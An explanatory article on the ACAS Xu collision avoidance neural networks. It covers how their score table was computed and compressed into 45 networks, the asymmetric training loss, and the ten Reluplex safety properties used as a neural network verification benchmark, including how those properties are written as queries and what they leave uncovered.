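# ACAS Xu neural networks as a test case for verifying learned collision avoidance

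## The collision avoidance system and its advisory table

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses the relative position and speeds of the aircraft carrying it (the ownship) and an aircraft it must avoid (the intruder) to advise the ownship to carry on or to turn left or right at a set rate. The advisory comes from a very large table of precomputed scores. In 2016, researchers trained neural networks to imitate an early version of this table because it was too big for certified avionics. A year later, 45 such networks served as the test case for Reluplex, a program that proves statements about neural networks.

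*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) described the networks as an early prototype, and no aircraft is known to carry them as certified avionics. But they have become the standard test case in neural network verification, the field that tries to prove how a network behaves on every input in some range. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) still calls them the most widely used reference implementation in the literature. Part of their appeal is that seven numbers describe the whole situation, there are only five possible answers, and a wrong answer can lead to a collision.

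### From TCAS II to ACAS Xu

All large commercial aircraft must carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which engineers developed after midair collisions between airliners. It is a last resort for when air traffic control and the pilots' own lookout have failed. American and European safety studies found that wide use of such systems cuts the risk of a midair collision by at least a factor of three, according to a standard reproduced by the document seller GlobalSpec. The current version, TCAS II, tells pilots to climb or descend. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) points out that it also raises many false alarms, which add to the pilots' workload.

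ACAS X is the family of systems meant to succeed TCAS II. Its designers specified what the system should achieve (few collisions, few needless alerts) and had a computer work out the best advisory for each situation, rather than writing the alerting rules by hand. ACAS Xa is for aircraft that now carry TCAS. ACAS Xu extends the design to unmanned aircraft, which vary more in their sensors and manoeuvrability, and adds horizontal advisories to the vertical ones. The 45 networks cover only the horizontal advisories.

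Unmanned aircraft need more from such a system than airliners do. US flight rules rely on a pilot to see and avoid other traffic, so operators of unmanned aircraft have had to use chase planes, ground observers or airspace closed to others. A "detect and avoid" system substitutes for the pilot's lookout. EUROCAE's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020), the European edition of the system's technical standard, divides that job into remaining well clear of other traffic, so that no danger develops, and avoiding a collision when one threatens. ACAS Xu does both. It must also handle intruders that transmit nothing about themselves, which the ownship has to detect with its own sensors.

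NASA's Ikhana aircraft carried ACAS Xu in a successful flight test in 2014, two years before the first of the networks.

### An encounter in seven numbers

Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe the horizontal logic with the following state variables.

| Variable | Meaning | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | Distance from ownship to intruder | feet |
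| θ | Angle to the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | radians |
| ψ | Heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | radians |
| v_own | Speed of the ownship | feet per second |
| v_int | Speed of the intruder | feet per second |
| τ | Time until loss of vertical separation | seconds |
| a_prev | Previous advisory | degrees per second |

The first five variables describe the horizontal geometry of the encounter. Altitude enters only through τ. The two aircraft are already level with each other when τ = 0, while a large τ means they will stay vertically separated for some time. The previous advisory is included for consistency, so that the system does not order a left turn and then immediately a right turn without good reason.

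The five advisories are clear of conflict (COC), weak left and weak right (turns at 1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (turns at 3 degrees per second). They are meant to prevent a near mid-air collision (NMAC), which in the horizontal analyses means that two aircraft with no vertical separation are less than 500 feet apart.

### Where the scores come from

The scores are the solution of a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a decision that someone must make again and again under uncertainty. The model consists of states (the possible encounters), actions (the advisories), the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward or penalty at each step. For collision avoidance the penalties fall on collisions and, much more lightly, on disruptive alerts. In its usual textbook form the score of advisory *a* in state *s* is

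Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

Here R is the immediate reward, the sum runs over every possible next state s′, and the maximum runs over the advisories a′ available in that state. The score of an advisory is its immediate reward plus the reward that the rest of the encounter will bring on average, if every later choice is the best one.

Each score depends on later scores, so dynamic programming starts at the last step, where there is no future and the scores are just the immediate rewards. A computer then works backward one step at a time, using the scores it has just calculated to score every state in the step before. It does all of this on the ground, so in flight the system only has to look up the scores.

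A table needs a finite number of entries, so the designers restricted each variable to a set of discrete values. Julian and colleagues worked with a grid of 120 million points, each with five scores, which takes over two gigabytes. Boniol and colleagues used five finer tables, one for each previous advisory. Each covers nearly 90 million states: 10 values of τ, 41 of ρ, 39 for each angle and 12 for each speed. "The ACAS Xu table" can therefore refer to different tables, and results about one do not necessarily hold for another.

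A real encounter almost never falls exactly on a grid point, so the system uses the nearest one. Because sensors are noisy, the system doesn't know the exact state either. A filter turns the measurements into several possible states, each with a weight, and the system picks the advisory with the best weighted average score. An advisory that is second best in every one of those states can have the best average, so a compressed version of the table has to reproduce the sizes of the scores as well as their order. Scores also let the system handle several intruders at once, either by adding each advisory's scores across intruders or by considering only the most threatening one.

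### One encounter by hand

Suppose the intruder is 6,000 feet away, slightly left of dead ahead (θ = 0.05, counting angles to the left as positive), and is flying in the opposite direction (ψ = π). The ownship flies at 600 feet per second and the intruder at 500. The aircraft are level (τ = 0) and the previous advisory was COC.

The two aircraft are closing at 1,100 feet per second. If neither turns, they will pass about 300 feet apart in about 5.5 seconds, which is a near mid-air collision (NMAC). The middle column below gives the closest approach under each advisory, assuming for simplicity that the ownship starts to turn at once and keeps turning, and that the intruder flies straight. The scores in the last column are invented for illustration.

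| Advisory | Closest approach | Score |
|---|---|---|
| COC | 300 ft | −62 |
| Weak left | 70 ft | −90 |
| Weak right | 530 ft | −24 |
| Strong left | 170 ft | −78 |
| Strong right | 760 ft | −9 |

The highest score is −9, so the advisory is strong right. A weak right turn would also avoid an NMAC, but by only 30 feet, and even a slight change in the intruder's course could eliminate that margin. The formula above includes this kind of risk in the score. Suppose a weak right turn incurs a 1-point penalty as a disturbance. With probability 0.9 it leads to a state whose best score is −20, and with probability 0.1 the intruder swerves and the best score is −50. The score for the weak right turn is then −1 + 0.9 × (−20) + 0.1 × (−50) = −24.

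Papers differ on whether the highest or lowest score marks the best advisory. Julian and colleagues choose the advisory with the highest score, as do Christensen and colleagues. In the 45 released networks the lowest score is best, as Katz and colleagues explain, and Boniol and colleagues likewise treat the table entries as expected costs and take the smallest. The two conventions differ only in sign, with a reward to maximise or a cost to minimise, but confusing them can select a dangerous advisory. If the invented scores are converted to costs (62, 90, 24, 78 and 9), strong right is still the best advisory because it has the lowest cost. Applying the highest-score rule to those costs would instead select weak left, which brings the aircraft within 70 feet of each other. For the released networks, then, "COC has the minimal score" means that the network outputs COC.

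### What there is to prove about a network

An ACAS Xu neural network computes its scores in layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant to each sum, and applies the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output of layer i is V_i = ReLU(W_i · V_{i−1} + B_i), where W_i holds the weights and B_i the constants. The output layer omits the ReLU because scores may be negative.

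Katz and colleagues give an example of a network with one input and two ReLU nodes that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which always equals x. Changing the minus sign between the two terms to a plus gives the absolute value of x, whose graph is two straight lines that meet in a kink at zero. Larger networks combine ReLU nodes in the same way. Fixing whether each node's input is positive or negative reduces the whole network to a single linear formula, valid in one region of the input space. The network is therefore piecewise linear, meaning that it consists of flat pieces joined at kinks.

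This makes exact proof possible in principle, because computers handle linear formulas well, but the number of pieces makes it difficult. Each of the 45 networks has five inputs, five outputs and six hidden layers with 300 ReLU nodes in total. τ and the previous advisory determine which network runs. Since each node can be positive or negative, a network allows up to 2^300 combinations.

A verification query specifies a region of inputs and a forbidden output. For the encounter above, the region might be every state with the intruder between 5,000 and 7,000 feet away, within 0.06 radians of straight ahead and flying towards the ownship, with some range for each speed. The forbidden output is COC, which for the released networks amounts to four linear inequalities, which require that the COC score be no higher than any of the other four. The verifier searches the region for an input that produces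 the forbidden output. If it finds one, the result is SAT, and that input is a counterexample to the property. If it proves that none exists, the result is UNSAT, and the property holds for every point in the region. Simulation cannot give this assurance, because it tests only finitely many of the region's infinitely many points. Katz and colleagues mention an earlier certification method that ran 1.5 million simulated encounters, and argue that even so many cannot rule out a fault somewhere in a continuous network.

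Such a proof covers a single evaluation of the network, so the property it establishes is called open-loop. A closed-loop property covers the whole encounter, in which each advisory turns the aircraft, the turn changes the state, and the new state produces the next advisory. A network can satisfy an open-loop property and still fail to keep the aircraft apart. For example, a network that alternates between strong right and strong left every second never outputs COC with an intruder ahead, so it passes the query above at every step. But the turns nearly cancel out, and in the encounter worked by hand the aircraft would still pass less than 500 feet apart.

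Katz and colleagues proved open-loop properties and left it to future work to verify that following the networks' advisories avoids collisions. Christensen and colleagues report that other researchers have since proved closed-loop properties for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, two simplified open-source imitations of the logic. HorizontalCAS fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second, and the full standards have state spaces up to four orders of magnitude larger than those of the imitations.

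### The standardized system in 2026

While researchers were studying the neural networks, ACAS Xu became a standard that uses tables computed offline instead. RTCA, the US body that writes avionics standards, and its European counterpart EUROCAE published it in December 2020 as DO-386 and ED-275. Unusually, the standard prescribes the algorithms themselves, written in the programming language Julia, whereas the general standard for detect and avoid systems sets only the required performance. An appendix explains how to stretch or shrink the geometry that the tables cover, but a manufacturer that does so must supply a separate safety case.

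In June 2026 the FAA (2026), the US aviation authority, still listed DO-386 among published standards awaiting its action, with an advisory circular on detect and avoid for unmanned aircraft expected in June 2028. The FAA has already issued equipment orders that set new minimum standards for detect and avoid systems and for airborne radar. These standards took effect on February 26, 2026, and include a class of radar designed to support ACAS Xu, according to Unmanned Airspace's *FAA releases TSOs for detect and avoid and air-to-air radar systems*. The installation guidance will come later, and a committee member complained about the delay, according to RTCA's *Program Management Committee Meeting Summary* (2026).

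The standard, DO-386, also needs revision. Work on ACAS Xr, another member of the family, revealed improvements that should go into Xu, but the FAA's program office lacked the resources to update it and would only write up the necessary changes, according to RTCA's *Draft minutes for Joint SC147/WG75 108th Plenary meeting on 12 June 2025* (2025). In Europe, EUROCAE had a draft revision, ED-275A, with a target date of June 30, 2026.

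It is harder to tell how far ACAS Xu has entered service. L3Harris' brochure *Airborne Detect and Avoid Solutions* (2021) advertised a plan to certify the company's T3CAS unit for ACAS Xu in 2022–23, but does not show that the unit was approved. Boniol and colleagues describe certified tables that hold the exact logic "used in operation". That may be true of some aircraft, but the FAA's list still shows the standard as awaiting action.

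## Compressing the table into 45 neural networks

Dynamic programming produced hundreds of gigabytes of scores for the horizontal logic of ACAS Xu. The designers made the table 180 times smaller by removing states in regions where the scores change smoothly, which left the grid of 120 million states described above. Its 600 million scores take up 2.4 GB. Julian and colleagues wanted a version smaller than 120 MB, a further 20-fold reduction.

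That limit is their estimate of what older avionics can hold, not a rule. Any modern computer can store 2 GB, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive, so they looked for something that would run on the hardware aircraft already have. AIN's *ACSS Among Teams Advancing Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aircraft* (2017) put the eventual database at up to 16 GB. The president of ACSS, the avionics maker whose computer hosted ACAS Xu in flight tests, told the magazine that the hard part was modifying, qualifying and testing the unit, not the memory size. Compression saves that effort only if regulators accept the compressed version, which was in doubt from the start. Julian, Lopez and colleagues proposed a neural network in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2016) but conceded that such networks raise "significant certification concerns".

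### Simpler ways to shrink the table

Ordinary file compression doesn't help, because the system would have to unpack the file in flight, and it needs the whole table in memory to track several intruders at once.

The 2016 paper also tested a compression method called origami, which split the table into 25 smaller ones, one for each pair of previous and new advisory, and stored similar tables only once. Left and right turns are roughly mirror images, so one table could often serve for both. The most faithful version took 812.6 MB and changed the best advisory in 0.34% of states. The smallest took 172.7 MB, still over the target, and changed the best advisory in 11.61% of states. It used a single pattern for every previous advisory, and in a head-on encounter it gave the same advisories whether the aircraft were already level with each other or a minute away from being level.

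Julian and colleagues then compared some standard machine learning methods. Linear regression had a typical error of 17.9 points, about the standard deviation of the scores, so it did no better than guessing the average every time. Decision trees were the best alternative to a network. A decision tree compares one variable with a threshold at each branch and stores a set of average scores at the end of each path. Trees of up to 100 MB had a typical error of more than 3 points. Their policy error, the share of states in which the best advisory differs from the table's, was over 6%.

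A decision tree cuts the state space into boxes and gives every state in a box the same scores. But the border between turning and carrying on depends on distance, angles and speeds together, so it runs diagonally across the boxes, and a tree needs a great many of them to follow it closely. A neural network can follow such a border with far fewer stored numbers. Julian and colleagues trained a network with seven inputs (one for each state variable), six hidden layers and five outputs. Its parameters, about 600,000 in all, take up 2.4 MB, a thousandth of the size of the table.

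### A loss function that protects the best advisory

Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from their targets. The usual loss for this kind of task is the mean squared error, which penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally. In many ACAS Xu states, the two best advisories have almost the same score, so a small error can reverse their order. Where the table advised a turn, a network trained with mean squared error gave the same advisory only 72–74% of the time.

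The obvious alternative is to train the network only to name the best advisory, as one would train an image classifier. That would throw away the sizes of the scores, which the system needs when it averages over several possible states. Julian and colleagues kept the squared error but multiplied it whenever an error pushed towards the wrong advisory. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, wrote out a later version of this asymmetric loss, which they used for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. If e is the network's score for an advisory minus the table's score, the loss for that advisory is

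- c(N − 1)(e² + |e|) if the advisory is the best one and its score is too low
- c(e² + |e|) if the advisory is not the best one and its score is too high
- e² in all other cases.

Here N is the number of advisories and c is a constant set to 40. The factor N − 1 compensates for each state having one best advisory and N − 1 others. The |e| term was new in this version. Squared error flattens out near zero, so training on it does little to correct small errors, but these can swap the order of advisories with close values.

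In one example state, the previous advisory was strong right. The scores are invented, and the highest is best. Networks A and B each get two of the five scores wrong by 0.4.

| Advisory | Table | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| COC | −5.0 | −5.0 | −5.0 |
| Weak left | −9.0 | −9.0 | −9.0 |
| Weak right | −3.0 | −3.4 | −2.6 |
| Strong left | −12.0 | −12.0 | −12.0 |
| Strong right | −3.6 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

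Both networks have a total squared error of 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, but the table's best advisory is weak right, and network A outputs strong right. The asymmetric loss penalises network A for scoring weak right too low, which adds 40 × 4 × (0.16 + 0.4) = 89.6 to the loss, and strong right too high, which adds 40 × (0.16 + 0.4) = 22.4. Its total is 112, while network B's is still 0.32. Training therefore favours networks like B, whose errors exaggerate the best advisory's lead.

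With the asymmetric loss, the network preserved 90–94% of the turning advisories, and its policy error over the whole table was 2.02%. Since it got at least 6% of the turns wrong, its overall error could be this low only if COC is the best advisory in roughly two thirds of the states or more. The overall figure therefore understates how often the network errs in states where the ownship has to turn, because it also counts a great many easy states.

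The network reproduced the order of the other advisories less accurately. In the 2016 paper, Julian and colleagues found a change among the top two advisories in 23.83% of states, and some change in the order of the five in 37.94%. The most faithful origami table had lower rates, 7.33% and 18.35%. The loss does little to preserve the order of the lower advisories, although their scores also count in the weighted average that determines the advisory in flight.

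### From one network to 45

The large network did better than the table in a simulation of 1.5 million encounters. It reduced the probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) from 1.546 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.272 × 10⁻⁴. It also alerted slightly less often and reversed turn direction less often.

According to Julian and colleagues, the network outperforms the table it copies because it varies smoothly between grid points, while the table jumps from one to the next. In one simulated encounter, the network alerted seven seconds earlier than the table, early enough to avoid an NMAC. The explanation is plausible, but the simulated encounters were mostly near misses, where an earlier alert usually helps. In 2016 Julian and colleagues warned that earlier alerts often mean more unnecessary ones, and that the reduction in alerts might not hold for a broader set of encounters.

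The bigger problem was that the network took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory. A single evaluation took only 0.6 milliseconds on a modern computer, but the system has to evaluate several possible states for each of up to 30 intruders and look ahead to estimate how long an advisory will last. That requires hundreds of evaluations within the one second between advisories, on much slower hardware.

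Julian and colleagues first tried pruning, repeatedly removing the 2% of connections with the smallest weights and retraining the rest. Image recognition networks can lose 90% of their connections this way without harm, but the ACAS Xu network's errors had doubled by the time 60% were gone. Even that much pruning would have fallen short of the 50-fold reduction needed.

The approach that worked was to split the training data by τ and previous advisory into 45 sets (nine values of τ times five advisories) and train a small network on each. In flight, the system runs only the network that matches the current τ and previous advisory. Each network is about 50 times smaller than the large one, so all 45 together take up about as much memory as the large one, but the system runs in 0.97 times the table's runtime. The large network took four days to train on four graphics processors, while each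 small one took about two hours and the whole set took a day.

The split prevents a network trained only on τ = 5 from learning from the states at τ = 10. The system also needs a rule for values of τ in between. For HorizontalCAS, which has a similar set of 40 networks, Julian and Kochenderfer round τ down to the nearest value that has a network.

### Two changes to the training

Before training the small networks, Julian and colleagues switched to an updated score table. The old one had produced too many split advisories, in which the system declares the aircraft clear of conflict in the middle of an encounter and then has to alert again. They then ran 10 million simulated encounters with the updated table and with three successive sets of 45 networks. Because both the table and the encounters had changed, these results cannot be compared with the earlier ones.

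| Version | P(NMAC) | P(alert) | P(reversal) | P(split) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated table | 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.6705 | 0.0270 | 0.0969 |
| Initial networks | 1.846 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.5668 | 0.0475 | 0.0701 |
| COC penalty removed from training data | 1.564 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.6098 | 0.0435 | 0.0754 |
| Online costs also used in training | 1.451 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.6513 | 0.0314 | 0.0801 |

The initial networks resulted in 25% more near mid-air collisions (NMACs) than the table. They alerted less often and changed the direction of a turn almost twice as often.

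One cause was a penalty in the table meant to keep alerts from ending too soon. It lowers the score of COC when the ownship is already turning and the two aircraft would pass within 4,000 feet of each other if they flew straight on. Dynamic programming spreads most penalties in the table to neighbouring states, which smooths them out. But this one stays inside a band with sharp edges, because once the system outputs COC, the previous advisory becomes COC and the penalty no longer applies.

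An intruder 40,000 feet away and flying in the opposite direction to the ownship would pass about 3,600 feet from it at θ = 0.09, where the penalty applies, and about 4,400 feet from it at θ = 0.11, where it does not. The COC score therefore jumps between two directions little more than one degree apart. In an example that Julian and colleagues plot, the score far from the ownship is about zero outside the band and −15 or lower inside it. A network computes a continuous function, so it can only approximate the jump with a very steep slope. Fitting that slope uses up parameters, and the resulting errors spread to other parts of the state space.

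They solved this by subtracting the penalty from the table before training and adding it back to the network's output in flight. This is easy because the penalty depends only on how close the aircraft would come on straight courses:

dx = v_int · cos ψ − v_own

dy = v_int · sin ψ

t = −ρ(cos θ · dx + sin θ · dy) / (dx² + dy²)

d = √((ρ cos θ + t · dx)² + (ρ sin θ + t · dy)²)

Here dx and dy are the components of the intruder's velocity relative to the ownship, t is the time until closest approach and d is the distance at that time. In the encounter worked by hand earlier, dx = −500 − 600 = −1,100 and dy = 0, which gives t just under 5.5 seconds and d = 300 feet. There would be no penalty because the previous advisory was COC, but if the previous advisory had been weak right, COC would have been penalised.

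Removing the penalty from the training data made the networks match the table better everywhere, including at close range. The NMAC probability fell to 1.564 × 10⁻⁴, but reversals hardly improved.

The remaining problem was with online costs, adjustments that the system makes to the scores in flight so that designers can tune its behaviour without recomputing the table. For example, after a strong turn the system lowers the scores of COC and the weak turns, so that it does not end the strong turn too early. These adjustments worked on the table but had much less effect on the networks, because the asymmetric loss had exaggerated the gap between the best advisory's score and the others.

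Suppose the online cost is 1 point in the invented state above. The table's score for weak right drops from −3.0 to −4.0, below the −3.6 for strong right, so the system keeps the strong turn, as its designers intended. In network B, weak right drops from −2.6 to −3.6 and still beats strong right at −4.0. Network B therefore gives the wrong advisory, even though it had the lower loss.

Julian and colleagues kept the target scores unchanged but redefined the best advisory in the loss as the one that scores highest after the online costs are applied to the table. In the example this is strong right, so the two losses swap, with network B now at 112 and network A at 0.32. Network A also gives the correct advisory in flight, because its weak right score falls to −4.4 while strong right stays at −3.2.

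The final networks had an NMAC probability of 1.451 × 10⁻⁴, against 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ for the table. I would not read this difference of about two NMACs per million encounters as an improvement in safety, but the networks matched the table's safety at a thousandth of its size. They also alerted less and split fewer advisories, but reversed direction about 16% more often. In a single demonstration, Julian and colleagues let ten simulated aircraft fly for 80 seconds with the networks in control, and no two came within 5,564 feet of each other.

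### The networks that became the benchmark

The files that Katz and colleagues released contain 45 networks with τ values of 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds. In their notation, the first subscript gives the previous advisory and the second gives τ, so N₁,₁ is the network for previous advisory COC and τ = 0, and N₂,₃ is the one for previous advisory weak left and τ = 5. MathWorks' *Explore ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, a guide to the files, describes the numbers in the file names in the opposite order, although its own example follows the order of Katz and colleagues.

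The guide includes a simple run of N₁,₁. The intruder approaches from the left, on course to hit the ownship after 100 seconds, and neither aircraft turns, whatever the network outputs. The output is COC at first. As the distance shrinks, it changes to weak right, then strong right, and finally strong left when the aircraft have almost met.

The network files come in two versions that take different inputs. One takes feet, radians and feet per second directly. The other, from the Verification of Neural Networks Competition, needs each input scaled by subtracting a fixed mean and dividing by a fixed range. For distance these are 19,791.091 and 60,261, so an intruder 6,000 feet away becomes −0.229. Its output scores are converted back by multiplying by 373.95 and adding 7.52. According to MathWorks, the two versions are otherwise equivalent, but giving one the inputs meant for the other produces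 meaningless advisories.

These networks most likely imitate a Run 2 table, but no document confirms this. The developers of ACAS Xu numbered versions of its logic as runs, and the networks' file names contain "run2a". Julian and Kochenderfer say only that the networks are prototypes trained on an early version of the table. AIN reported that flight tests of Run 2 took place in 2016. Davies and Wu (2018), in *Comparative Analysis of ACAS-Xu and DAIDALUS Detect-and-Avoid Systems*, report that Run 3 flew between June and August 2017, by which time Katz and colleagues had put their files online.

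Julian and colleagues describe small networks with six hidden layers of 45 units, or about 11,000 parameters each, but the released networks have six hidden layers of 50 units, or 13,305 parameters each. The 45 released networks have 598,725 parameters in total, almost exactly the 600,000 of the large network they replaced. The layers of 50 may therefore come from an earlier design, or the 45 in the paper may be an error.

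It is also unknown whether the released networks include either of the two changes to the training. Katz and colleagues explain the split into 45 networks but not the COC penalty or the online costs. They also planned to retrain at least one network after finding that it disagreed with the table. The NMAC probability of 1.451 × 10⁻⁴ therefore may not hold for the benchmark networks.

The uncertainty also affects what a proof about the networks means. If the training data left out the COC penalty, the system has to add it back to the raw COC score, and a verifier that examines only the network would be checking a different decision from the one the aircraft acts on. This problem could affect the 36 networks whose previous advisory is not COC, but not the other nine, because the penalty never applies to them.

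## The ten safety properties and their use as a benchmark

To test Reluplex, Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties that the 45 networks should have. They wanted to check that the networks do not advise needless turns, that each region of similar encounters gets one consistent advisory, and that strong turns do not appear when τ is large. Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, who co-wrote the paper, had helped build the networks. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, credit the properties to the engineers who designed the collision avoidance software, though they count nine.

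| No. | Meaning | ρ (ft) | θ (rad) | ψ (rad) | v_own (ft/s) | v_int (ft/s) | Required output | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | COC does not get a very bad score when the intruder is distant and much slower | ≥ 55,947.691 | any | any | ≥ 1,145 | ≤ 60 | COC score at most 1,500 | All 45 |
| 2 | COC is never the worst advisory for the same kind of intruder | ≥ 55,947.691 | any | any | ≥ 1,145 | ≤ 60 | COC score not the highest | The 36 whose previous advisory is not COC |
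| 3 | No COC when the intruder is close ahead and oncoming | 1,500 to 1,800 | −0.06 to 0.06 | ≥ 3.10 | ≥ 980 | ≥ 960 | COC score not the lowest | All except N₁,₇, N₁,₈ and N₁,₉ |
| 4 | No COC when the ownship is catching up with an intruder close ahead | 1,500 to 1,800 | −0.06 to 0.06 | 0 | ≥ 1,000 | 700 to 800 | COC score not the lowest | All except N₁,₇, N₁,₈ and N₁,₉ |
| 5 | Strong right for a very near intruder on the left | 250 to 400 | 0.2 to 0.4 | −π to −π + 0.005 | 100 to 400 | 0 to 400 | Strong right score lowest | N₁,₁ |
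| 6 | COC when the intruder is far enough away and not ahead | 12,000 to 62,000 | 0.7 to π, or −π to −0.7 | −π to −π + 0.005 | 100 to 1,200 | 0 to 1,200 | COC score lowest | N₁,₁ |
| 7 | No strong turn while vertical separation is large | 0 to 60,760 | −π to π | −π to π | 100 to 1,200 | 0 to 1,200 | Neither strong turn has the lowest score | N₁,₉ |
| 8 | Either COC or more weak left while vertical separation is large | 0 to 60,760 | −π to −0.75π | −0.1 to 0.1 | 600 to 1,200 | 600 to 1,200 | COC or weak left score lowest | N₂,₉ |
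| 9 | A weak right turn gives way to strong left for a nearby intruder on the right | 2,000 to 7,000 | −0.4 to −0.14 | −π to −π + 0.01 | 100 to 150 | 0 to 150 | Strong left score lowest | N₃,₃ |
| 10 | COC for a far-away intruder | 36,000 to 60,760 | 0.7 to π | −π to −π + 0.01 | 900 to 1,200 | 600 to 1,200 | COC score lowest | N₄,₅ |

The lowest score marks the best advisory, and a positive θ means the intruder is on the left. Where the table gives only one limit, the other is the edge of the networks' input range, which property 7 covers in full. Property 6 extends 1,240 feet beyond that range.

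Property 1 bounds a single score, so it does not determine the advisory. A network could give COC a score of 1,400 and still advise a strong left turn. Property 2 concerns the ranking of the scores, but it is also weak, because COC only has to score better than one of the other four advisories. Properties 3 and 4 rule out COC when an intruder is close ahead but allow any of the four turns.

The remaining six properties each require consistent behaviour in one region of one network's input space. Properties 5 and 9 require a particular strong turn, and 6 and 10 require COC. Property 7 forbids strong turns, and property 8 allows the network only to continue or end a weak left turn.

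### Why properties 3 and 4 leave out three networks

N₁,₇, N₁,₈ and N₁,₉ run when the previous advisory was COC and the aircraft are 60, 80 or 100 seconds from losing vertical separation. Katz and colleagues do not explain why they left these networks out of properties 3 and 4, but a likely reason is that the aircraft would pass each other while still vertically separated. In property 3 they approach each other at about 1,940 feet per second or more, so they pass within a second. In property 4 the ownship overtakes the intruder within about nine seconds. COC is therefore the right advisory in these cases, and an alert would be a nuisance.

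MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* tests both properties on all 45 networks. Both fail on these three and hold on the other 42.

Geometry alone can't explain the exceptions, though. If it did, N₁,₆, where τ is 40 seconds, would also be an exception, yet both properties hold there. The networks with a τ of 60 seconds or more whose previous advisory was a turn would be exceptions too. Katz and colleagues noticed that the networks strongly tend to repeat the previous advisory, which may be why the ones that were already advising a turn continue to do so. The exceptions therefore seem to reflect how the networks behave rather than a rule about when an alert is necessary.

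### From a sentence to a query

A solver needs a condition such as "the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the ownship" written as numerical limits on the five inputs, in the units that the network file expects. The conversion for property 3 and the scaled version of the networks is as follows.

| Input | Physical range | Scaling | Range in the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₀ | ρ from 1,500 to 1,800 | (ρ − 19,791.091) / 60,261 | −0.303531 to −0.298553 |
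| X₁ | θ from −0.06 to 0.06 | θ / 2π | −0.009549 to 0.009549 |
| X₂ | ψ from 3.10 to π | ψ / 2π | 0.493380 to 0.5 |
| X₃ | v_own from 980 to 1,200 | (v_own − 650) / 1,100 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| X₄ | v_int from 960 to 1,200 | (v_int − 600) / 1,200 | 0.3 to 0.5 |

These are the limits used in CAISAR's *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, a tutorial for an open-source verification platform.

The next step is the output. Let Y₀ to Y₄ be the scores for COC, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. Property 3 requires Y₀ to be higher than at least one of the others, for every input in the region. Since the solver searches for a violation, the query has to state the opposite:

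Y₀ ≤ Y₁, Y₀ ≤ Y₂, Y₀ ≤ Y₃ and Y₀ ≤ Y₄

With the ten input limits, that makes 14 inequalities. A tie between COC and the next-best advisory counts as a violation here, as it does in *SpecRepair* (2021), a paper on repairing networks.

The scores need no conversion for this property because the same scaling applies to all five and doesn't change their order. Only Property 1 needs a conversion, because it compares a score with a fixed number. Its limit of 1,500 becomes (1,500 − 7.52) / 373.95, or about 3.991.

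Negation makes some of the other queries longer. Property 5 requires strong right to have the lowest score, so a violation is any input for which COC, weak left, weak right or strong left scores at least as low. This gives four alternatives with one inequality each. Property 6 requires the same of COC, which also gives four alternatives, but its θ range comes in two pieces, so there are eight combinations. Property 7 has two alternatives, one for each strong turn, with four inequalities each. According to CAISAR, the verifier Marabou does not support "or" in a query, so the platform splits such a query into separate ones and combines the answers.

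All of this leaves room for mistakes that no solver would detect. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that whoever writes the query has to negate the property by hand. Someone who forgot to negate property 3 would only be checking whether the network avoids COC for at least one input, and would learn almost nothing from the result.

In *The CAISAR Platform*, Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) describe a similar danger with scaling, which they call the embedding gap. Neither the network file nor the property file has to record the conversion from physical units. If someone entered 1,500 for X₀ without scaling it, the query would describe an intruder more than 17,000 miles away. The solver would still return an answer, possibly a valid proof about an encounter that can't happen.

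### What the ten properties leave uncovered

Properties 5 to 10 each apply to a single network, and 5 and 6 apply to the same one, so together they cover only five of the 45 networks. For the other 40, only properties 3 and 4 restrict which advisory the network gives. Property 3 covers about one 40-millionth of a network's input range by volume. Property 4 fixes ψ at zero, so its region has no volume. Properties 1 and 2 cover about 0.02% of the input range.

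Volume is a crude measure because it counts every combination of inputs equally, and most combinations are harmless. A few well-chosen regions could contain the most dangerous encounters, but several of these regions are oddly placed for that purpose.

In property 3 at τ = 0, the aircraft are already level with each other and pass in under a second. A strong turn moves the ownship only about 20 feet sideways in that time, so a near mid-air collision (NMAC) follows whatever the network outputs. In property 5, the aircraft are level and at most 400 feet apart, so the NMAC has already happened. Among the properties that require an alert, only 4 and 9 include encounters in which a turn could still prevent an NMAC.

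The largest gap is crossing traffic, because none of the ten properties requires the ownship to turn for an intruder that is about to cross its path. Properties 1 and 2 concern distant intruders, and property 7 only forbids strong turns. In the other seven, the intruder flies in nearly the same direction as the ownship or nearly the opposite one.

The properties also leave gaps in the other two variables, the previous advisory and τ. When the previous advisory was strong right, only the first four properties apply. No property requires a particular advisory at τ = 1, 10, 40, 60 or 80. Even if all ten held wherever they apply, most of what the networks do would remain unchecked.

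### From ten properties to 186 instances

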